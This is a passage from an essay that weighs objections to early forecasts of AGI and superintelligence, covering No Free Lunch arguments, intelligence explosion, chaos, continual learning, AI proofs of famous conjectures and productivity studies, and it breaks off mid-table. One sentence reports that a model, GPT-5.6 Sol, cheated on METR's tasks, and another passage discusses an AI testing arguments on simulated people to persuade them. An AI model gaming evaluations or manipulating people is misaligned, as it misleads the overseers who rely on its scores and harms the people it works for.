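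LeCun's own version of the theorem nearly answers his objection. He told Manyika that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, because almost everything is random apart from a tiny number of simple things. But those simple things include most of what people want a machine to learn. As *What are the No Free Lunch theorems* points out, AGI has to work in only one universe, and ours is far from random.

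### How a more general theorem could matter

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter answered the No Free Lunch objection in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, with more weight given to simple ones. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. The theorem doesn't apply because the environments aren't weighted equally. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every environment. But a system could score well on it while failing in most of the complicated environments.

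Legg and Hutter admitted that there might be a more general theorem that limits every machine that can actually be built, though they knew of none. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly suggests that a mind that works well in most environments may be possible but extremely hard to produce. If so, early dates for AGI would be doubtful. The existing theorem is no evidence for this, because it doesn't measure how hard real-world problems are.

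General learning also has limits unrelated to the theorem. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner that expects simple patterns can beat chance, but they call their first result "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish by how much. They also show how a good learner can fail. In their example, each of the 16 four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111 is labeled with its first digit. The first eight are all labeled zero, so a learner that sees only those guesses zero for the rest and gets all eight wrong. If the same learner sees a random selection instead, it will probably get nearly all the rest right. Minds do have blind spots they can't see, as the 2026 paper argues, but some of these come from narrow experience and disappear with broader experience.

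### Generality comes in degrees

Yudkowsky wrote his reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He was answering the AI researcher François Chollet, who had also used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that no mind is perfectly general but argues that some are much more general than others.

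His example is predicting a series of coin tosses. One method always expects heads with a probability of 73%. A second, Laplace's rule, estimates the probability from what has come up so far. After *m* heads and *n* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). The third predictor is a person who can also spot repeating patterns. If each bets on the likelier side, they guess these shares of the tosses correctly in the long run:

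| Source of the tosses | Fixed 73% rule | Laplace's rule | Person who spots patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fixed rule is specialized for one coin, and even on that coin Laplace's rule matches it after a couple of hundred tosses. Laplace's rule does far better elsewhere. The person does at least as well as Laplace's rule on every row. These predictors lose little accuracy by being more general, even on the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn.

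Predictors can be ranked clearly by generality because none loses in the long run to a less general one. People and chess programs are harder to compare, since each is better than the other at something, but a person can learn chess, cooking and law, while a chess program can't learn cooking or law. Yudkowsky makes the point by noting that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, though both evolved for particular surroundings.

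### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

The best-known reply to LeCun came from Demis Hassabis in December 2025, two months before the paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun had said on a podcast, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment.

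Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both brains and AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer that can run any program. Elon Musk agreed with him.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. If brains are, their limited memory, time and attention still restrict them to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

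In an earlier podcast, *Yann LeCun: Benchmarks for Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun started a similar argument from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Even ten fibres, each on or off, can carry 1,024 different signals, and the number of ways to sort those signals into two groups has 309 digits. Neither a brain nor a computer could represent more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities for a million fibres, and nearly all of those possibilities follow no pattern and would never need to be learned. A human, an octopus and a thermostat would all score close to zero on this measure, so we can't use it to compare how general they are.

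Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, because it can run any program that fits in its memory, but it is not intelligent. It is more useful to ask how many real problems a mind can learn to solve in a reasonable time. Neither man addresses this, though Hassabis came closer when he remarked that "it's amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place".

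### Bad at arithmetic, good at building calculators

Arithmetic is good evidence that human intelligence is narrow if generality means the range of things people do well by instinct, leaving out what they can invent. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. LeCun gives the similar example of people who once made careers of calculating tables of logarithms, a job that computers now do far better.

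But anyone who has learned long multiplication can do the same calculation on paper, with 100 multiplications of single digits and some careful adding. People also invented the calculator, which gives the answer at once. The range of things people can learn or build is much wider than the range of things they are born good at, and the chess example shows only what a person can do without help.

Goldfeder and colleagues could object that the calculator took centuries of mathematics and engineering, so the credit belongs to civilisation rather than to any one brain. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* likewise describes people with computers and organisations as more general than people alone, but adds that these combinations have their own blind spots.

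The objection is fair, but forecasts of AGI concern machines that could replace people at work. People at work have tools and colleagues, so the AI should be allowed the same help. A system that can't play chess but can write a chess program has no serious weakness at chess. The agent that ran the Stockholm café lost track of its old orders, where a forgetful human manager would have started keeping a list. The agent's failure to find such a remedy is better evidence of narrowness than its weak memory is.

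### What the objection means for the dates

LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and said that he objected to the word "general". He prefers "artificial superintelligence", because using that term requires no assumption about human intelligence. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* observed that machines that surpass people in every domain would meet most people's definition of AGI.

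LeCun has called people who predict AGI in a year or two "completely delusional" because he thinks language models can't cope with the physical world and AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. This reason is separate from his view that human intelligence is specialised, since someone could accept that view and still expect the breakthroughs next year. Hassabis, who rejects LeCun's view of human intelligence, agreed with him in January 2026 that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos.

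If anything, human narrowness makes early superhuman performance more likely. If people are bad at chess, a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them, and the same may be true of other skills that evolution didn't select for, such as proving theorems or writing code. People are harder to beat at skills that evolution refined over millions of years, such as handling objects and moving through a crowded room. Moravec's paradox therefore suggests early dates for milestones that involve only cognitive work and later ones for HLMI and full automation of labour, which include manual work.

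Specialisation is also compatible with the first step towards an intelligence explosion. AI research is a speciality, so a Superhuman AI Researcher could be the kind of system that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

The second step would be harder if each field needed its own system and period of practice. Tadepalli would then be right to doubt that success at AI research would quickly carry over to other fields, and superintelligence would arrive field by field. How long this took would depend on how fast the AI researcher could build a good learner for each new field, which is the speed of adaptation that the 2026 paper proposes to measure.

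## The objection that intelligence cannot be ranked on one scale

If machines overtake people in one field at a time, there may never be a moment when they are at human level overall. People who discuss AGI often assume there will be. They picture a ladder with narrow AI, such as a chess program, at the bottom, AGI at human level in the middle, and superintelligence at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence. They find it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to broaden until it had humanlike abilities.

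The linear model ranks minds on a single scale but doesn't specify how fast they improve. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion still seem to depend on this model, because intelligence can't be plotted on a graph or grow exponentially if it is not a single quantity.

### Skipping the human level

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the middle step of the scale, AGI. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. She considers today's chatbots already general, because they combine text, images and sound across many topics, but she calls them "savant systems" rather than strict AGIs. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, yet they invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes.

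Even if developers fixed all these faults, the result wouldn't be a strict AGI, because it would write and recall far faster than any person, and nobody would slow it down just to meet a definition. AI could therefore go from savant to superintelligence without ever resembling a human. Schneider worries that people waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign will not get one.

Her argument works against strict AGI, but most forecasters use a looser definition that allows an AGI to exceed people as well as match them. A savant with its faults fixed would qualify. Her point still affects the forecast dates, because an AI can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others that look similar or easier. Such an AI reaches AGI only when its weakest important ability catches up, and by then its other abilities may have been superhuman for years. The gap between AGI and superintelligence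 could therefore be short in many fields, even if AI never improved itself.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Schneider's critique. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mental processes. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either, because it has no body to feed and evolution did not shape it. Strangeness is a relation between two minds, not a defect in one, so our tendency to lose track after a handful of items would be just as strange relative to a machine.

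Critics object to "human level" as a standard for several reasons. It shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once computers mastered it. It is also arbitrary, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody uses them as the benchmark. Above all, it is vague. Giving a mind an overall score requires listing the kinds of task, weighting them and combining the results. For any scheme that does this, an equally plausible one would give a very different answer.

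Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one underlying capacity produces all the others. If one did, a single scale would still make sense. But picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, and there is little reason to think it draws on the same capacity as solving word puzzles. They treat general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, but they see no neutral way to count kinds of goal or environment.

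They draw two lessons for testing AI. The first is that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system is unintelligent. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though some critics had concluded from such mistakes that the systems understand nothing. Humans also make strange mistakes when they see optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence. The second lesson is that a high IQ test score doesn't show broad ability in a machine, even if it does in a person.

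Both lessons seem right, but they apply to isolated results. If a system keeps failing at something that most jobs require, such as remembering last week's orders, the failure counts against it however strange its mind is.

### Two systems that nobody can rank

In a 2017 *WIRED* essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than us. He expected AI to be a collection of alien minds, each better than people at some things but none better at everything.

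The invented scores below show when he is right. The "best human" column gives the score of the best person at each ability, so it combines several people.

| Ability | System A | System B | Best human | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 98 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Writing code | 95 | 65 | 75 | 97 |
| Keeping track of a long project | 30 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Negotiating | 50 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
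| Reading a cluttered scene | 45 | 70 | 90 | 92 |
| Average with equal weights | 64 | 70 | 82 | 93 |
| Average with 35% each for theorems and code, 10% each for the rest | 80 | 66 | 79 | 96 |

System B beats System A with equal weights, but if theorems and code count for more, A beats B and narrowly beats the best humans. Whether A is smarter than B, or than the best humans, therefore depends on the weights.

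System C, by contrast, beats the best human on every row, so it has the higher average whatever the weights are, provided none is negative. Mathematicians call this dominance, and it doesn't require a common scale. "Smarter than humans" therefore has a clear meaning for System C, even though intelligence has five dimensions here. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise notes that an AI could be radically non-human and still be comparable with people one dimension at a time.

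Top-Expert-Dominating AI is defined by dominance, as its name suggests. The AI Futures Project originally required it to be at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The word "virtually" makes the comparison depend slightly on how abilities are weighted. Suppose an AI is 10 points above the best humans on four abilities and 30 points below them on a fifth. The humans have the higher weighted average only if the fifth ability gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

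Kelly and his successors can reply that such a system will never exist. Kelly thinks every design involves trade-offs, and he points out that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds work differently from AI. But these are predictions about what engineers can build, and they make sense only if "better at everything" does. Trade-offs are also weaker evidence than they look, because a general system might lose to a specialized system at every task and still beat people at all of them.

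The objection is a more serious problem for the methods behind the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model tracks skill at AI research and then converts it into general ability, a step the group calls "very rough". The conversion is easy if intelligence lies on one scale, because a system that improves in one field improves in all of them. But if abilities are separate, each needs its own forecast.

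### Do AI's abilities rise together?

Statistics can partly test whether abilities are separate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. That figure is inflated because newer models are better at nearly everything, but the factor still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

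Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as companies specialise. Its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. But each group had only seven models, and no second factor passed his statistical test.

He also reports that most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated once the common factor is removed, and he reads this as a trade-off between skills. But removing the factor probably creates much of the negative correlation. When five tests contribute almost equally to a common factor, as these do, what is left of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. The remaining correlations must then average about −0.25, and his average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated, competition mathematics with PhD-level science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative.

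Larger samples also suggest a general factor alongside more specific ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common factor in the creativity of 83 models, which remained after controlling for abstract reasoning.

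These results support ranking language models against one another, at least on tests of this kind. They give much less support for ranking models against people, because a factor describes how models differ, not how high they score. If every model were excellent at mathematics and terrible at remembering a long project, and newer models were slightly better at both, the two abilities would be almost perfectly correlated, even though the models were still as uneven as System A. A rising general score is therefore a poor guide to when the weakest ability will reach human level.

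### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Other critics accept that machines might become much smarter but doubt that greater intelligence would achieve as much as forecasters expect. François Chollet argued this in 2017 in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky, in a reply for MIRI, quoted the essay and answered it passage by passage.

Chollet first claims that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. People with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its great problems. He concludes that our surroundings, not our brains, limit what we achieve. He also argues that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, because the knowledge needed to build it is stored in books, tools and institutions. In his view, no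 single AI could then outdo civilisation at creating the next one.

Yudkowsky answers that the same reasoning would show that humans can't achieve much more than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings. He argues that differences between people are a poor guide to how much minds can differ, because all human brains have nearly the same design. A single mind can also beat a crowd, as Garry Kasparov did in 1999 when he won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. And any mind needs some experience to learn a new situation, but not necessarily a lot.

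The comparison with chimpanzees is less decisive than it looks, because much of our lead over them comes from accumulated culture, as Chollet says. Krakauer points out that writing, mathematics and science all appeared after the human brain had stopped evolving in any substantial way. But AI doesn't have to accumulate that culture again, because it learns from what people have written. If Chollet is right, an isolated machine could not become powerful by thought alone, but an AI with internet access, a laboratory and millions of users still might.

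He also claims that self-improvement is common and doesn't explode. Better robots build better robots and investors reinvest their profits, but some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. Science is his main example. He thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the 50 years before, although science had far more people and better tools in the later period. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement can speed up problem-solving but expects bottlenecks to prevent an explosion.

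Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, which could not happen if progress were always linear. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames badly run institutions. He also suggests that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, bottlenecks might limit the speedup in progress to 50-fold, which would still be enormous.

The economy is a self-improving system that grows exponentially, so the claim that such systems can't is false. But its growth isn't an explosion, because at 3% a year it takes 23 years to double, and the doublings don't get steadily shorter. Science is better evidence for Chollet, because discoveries seem to get harder to find. However, better AI can immediately supply more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists. The history of science therefore makes diminishing returns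 likely, but doesn't show that they would outweigh the extra labour. Chollet's 2017 example that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920 is also weaker now, because AI's progress in mathematics has since been fast enough to change Patel's forecast.

### Answers that thinking can't supply

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take months or years, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, so people must check it against the real process, which takes longer.

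This limit would rule out a cure for ageing in the week after superintelligence arrives. An AI could still choose better experiments and run many at once, and Kelly agrees that AI could accelerate science. The limit matters least in mathematics and software, where a computer can do most of the checking. An AI could therefore surpass every human expert in those fields long before it changed medicine.

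Kelly also wrote that there was no evidence of AI's performance doubling at regular intervals. METR's measurements of time horizons have since provided some, though only for certain kinds of task, mostly in software.

### What chaos makes unpredictable

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits how good any mind can be at some skills. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails, no matter how much thought or data goes into it. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days.

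Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius *R*, separated by gaps of length *L*. Each bounce off a curved surface spreads two nearly identical paths apart, so after *N* bounces:

uncertainty in position ≥ (2*L*/*R*)^*N* × starting uncertainty

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold per bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball might miss the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting many more bounces than that. Extra precision helps little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three predictable bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine.

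Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Experts catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The argument that chaos protects people from a superintelligence requires humans to have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which seems very unlikely.

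Chaos would rule out plans that rely on a long chain of exact predictions, such as making a remark to one person that eventually leads a stranger to build a weapon. It might also make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that neurons can behave chaotically, in which case even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI then couldn't test thousands of arguments on a simulated person and use the one that worked. It could still learn what usually persuades people, as a good salesperson does.

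None of these limits prevents a machine from matching the best humans, who face them too. They matter more for superintelligence, which has to be far better than people. A machine can do no better than draw against a careful human at noughts and crosses, and neither people nor machines can predict a pinball's path beyond a dozen bounces. Machines can greatly outperform us only at tasks like chess, which are hard but predictable.

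The disagreement is then about how many important tasks resemble chess. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think long-term planning is closer to pinball. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds that conclusion unlikely, because chief executives may have been chosen partly for charisma and because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

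## The objection that machines and their builders are less capable than claimed

Chaos and slow experiments would limit any machine, however clever. Many critics raise a more immediate objection, that today's AI systems and the companies building them are less capable than the early forecasts assume. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. Others think language models lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it takes a long time to turn skill at tests into useful work.

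A critic can hold any one of these views and reject the others, so each needs its own evidence. It also helps to decide in advance what would refute each view. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains that sceptics name a feat that would change their minds and then pick a new one when AI achieves it. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward.

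### Whether anyone knows how to build a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) responds to several Anthropic employees who had written online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He replies that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and don't even know whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks many key innovations are still missing, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The companies hope their models will find these innovations themselves. Newport calls this a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, and links to Good's essay.

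"Knowing how" to build something can mean understanding how the finished thing works, as an engineer understands a bridge. Nobody understands a modern AI model that well, but companies build them anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* uses Go to explain how this is possible. The program starts as a learning algorithm and becomes a Go-playing one after enough games against itself. Its designers chose how it learns, but they could not have written down the strategy it found. Evolution also produced human intelligence with no understanding involved.

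Builders may not know what a model will be able to do. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

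However, builders need a way to tell a better system from a worse one, because training strengthens whatever scores well. In Go the score is who won, and in mathematics a computer can check the proof. Nobody has a comparable score for running a government department or for deciding which scientific questions are worth ten years of work. Newport's claim is most convincing for abilities like these, where builders may not know what to reward.

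His remark about scaling is a weaker objection than it seems. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that many AI researchers agree with it, but few forecasters rely on larger models alone. Most also expect gains from reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools.

Calling self-improvement a trope doesn't show that it won't happen, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it may have begun. But even doubling the pace of research would not be enough to meet the early dates if many innovations are missing. If six are missing and researchers normally find one every three years, they would finish in 2044 at that pace and in 2035 at twice that pace. To finish by the end of 2030, they would have to work at more than four times the normal pace. The early forecasts can therefore be right only if research keeps accelerating or few innovations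 are missing.

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI from any company would refute most of Newport's claim, or all of it if the AI used only today's methods. An AI that invented a better training method than the best human one would be earlier evidence against him, but the models that Epoch AI tested in October could not do this.

### What machines might be missing

Critics who try to name the missing innovations often mention continual learning. After training a model, a company normally leaves its internal settings fixed. An agent can keep notes and reread its earlier messages, but it doesn't get better at a job through months of practice as a new employee does. This is the main reason Patel doubts that a system like GPT-6 could automate office work. The agent in the Stockholm café had a similar problem.

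AI models may also lack an understanding of cause and effect. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle back up won't keep the storm away. Critics argue that a model trained to predict text learns which statements go together, not what would happen if someone intervened. This argument is less convincing for AI agents, because they intervene. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program has done a small experiment, and reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing changes that work. Most of this practice is in software, though, so an agent might understand what causes a program to crash much better than what causes a customer to leave.

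People also learn from far fewer examples than models do. A child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, while the largest language models train on more than 10 trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. A model can learn an invented word from a single example in a conversation, but it normally does not retain the word after the conversation ends, so the problem is partly another case of poor continual learning.

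All these arguments assume that machines lack an ability and that the work requires it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) disputes the second assumption, arguing that if AI can't do a job, a company can pay enough people to be recorded doing it and add the recordings to the next model's training data. That model could then learn the job from a million examples, even if it couldn't learn it from ten.

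This would probably work for common jobs that change slowly, such as processing insurance claims, but less well for jobs that only a few hundred people do or where last year's recordings are already out of date. It also can't produce superintelligence by itself, because nobody can record a person doing superhuman work.

To refute the claim about continual learning, an AI would have to work in an unfamiliar job for a year, without retraining by its maker, and reduce its mistakes as quickly as a new employee does. A suitable test for cause and effect is whether the AI can explain a laboratory problem outside its training with no more experiments than a good scientist needs. For learning from few examples, it would have to master a newly invented game in no more rounds than a person needs. If AI did nearly every job well without passing these tests, it would still lack something, as the critics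 claim, but the gap would not matter for the forecasts.

### AI's proofs of open problems

A famous open problem is a good test of whether AI can do more than repeat what people have written, because nobody has written the answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 new mathematical results from its internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems where even a good approximate answer is hard to find (Aaronson 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*).

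One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the model's proof used a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness". Another result, on quantum computing, was the opposite of what most experts had expected. Such results are hard to explain as rearrangements of existing proofs.

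The results also took little computation to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November, took much more human work. The hypothesis limits the error in a simple estimate of how many primes there are up to any number *n*. In this estimate, each whole number *x* has a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. Up to a million, the estimate gives about 78,630 primes, about 130 more than the true number of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

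Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A written version would have taken more than 250,000 pages.

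The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, compiles, and proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP three days after Alpöge's announcement. This conjecture from the 1970s concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate with few additions and multiplications, and mathematicians had treated it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. The two proofs gave slightly different bounds, so this skill is not limited to one company's model.

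### How far the proofs bear on other work

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Gary Marcus (2026) says he thinks people have misread the Riemann proof. He calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Claude could not have found it without an exceptional mathematician. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that took people years to write. Medicine and business have no comparable library. He compares the result to Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov in 1997, when a special-purpose machine triumphed but its success didn't generalise to much else.

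He is right about Alpöge's part, but the October results needed little guidance. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that *Quanta Magazine* drew the same contrast between Alpöge's months of work and OpenAI's single prompts. The comparison with Deep Blue is also unfair, because Deep Blue could only play chess. People also use Claude to write software and answer letters, and OpenAI's model solved problems in most areas of mathematics.

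Marcus's point about checking is much stronger. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If it can try 100 times and has a perfect checker, its chance of finding a correct solution is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Without a checker, it has 100 answers, of which about five are right, and no reliable way to pick one of those five. The same AI would therefore be excellent at mathematics, where its answers can be checked, and very poor at accounting if they can't be checked there.

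Mathematics provides some evidence of this effect. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that several AI results had needed a retraction by then, none of which had a Lean certificate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with Marcus about why the method works but draws a different conclusion. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

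The results of AI research are probably harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a tax return. Researchers can score a new model on benchmarks, but training it takes time and money, so they can't make thousands of attempts as easily as a theorem-prover can. A model can also score well for the wrong reasons, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tasks. So Yudkowsky's conclusion is plausible for speeding up code, where a test takes minutes, but much less certain for choosing the direction of a research programme.

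AI may also become able to check more kinds of work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was trying to prove the same hypothesis without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. If AI can find faults this reliably in ordinary writing, Marcus's distinction between mathematics and other work will matter less.

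The proofs also showed that AI can explain its work poorly, a weakness that would matter in most jobs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she had to ask another model to collect the main claims from different parts of the text. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must give people insight, which these proofs have not done.

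That claim is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't make the theorems less true. But an office worker who found the right answer and couldn't explain it to colleagues would often be of little use to them.

The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the view that original mathematics requires human-style learning or understanding. But they provide little evidence about how well machines would perform in jobs with vague goals and no checker, and they don't test learning over months in the same workplace.

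### From tests to work

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Their argument doesn't depend on any shortcoming in AI itself. A new method first has to become a reliable product. Companies then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it, and laws and habits have to change too. Each stage limits how quickly this can happen, so a sudden jump in test scores doesn't lead to an equally sudden jump in what the economy can produce.

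Tests can also measure the wrong thing. A model may do very well on the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't what lawyers do at work. One of the essay's examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

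Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal" in "normal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The view is about how technology spreads, so it could be right even if models keep improving quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

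### What happened when AI helped programmers

Software is the fairest place to test this argument, because AI is good at coding and programmers adopted it early. In the first half of 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

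METR began a larger experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026. By April it had also surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed.

| Evidence | People | Effect of AI | 
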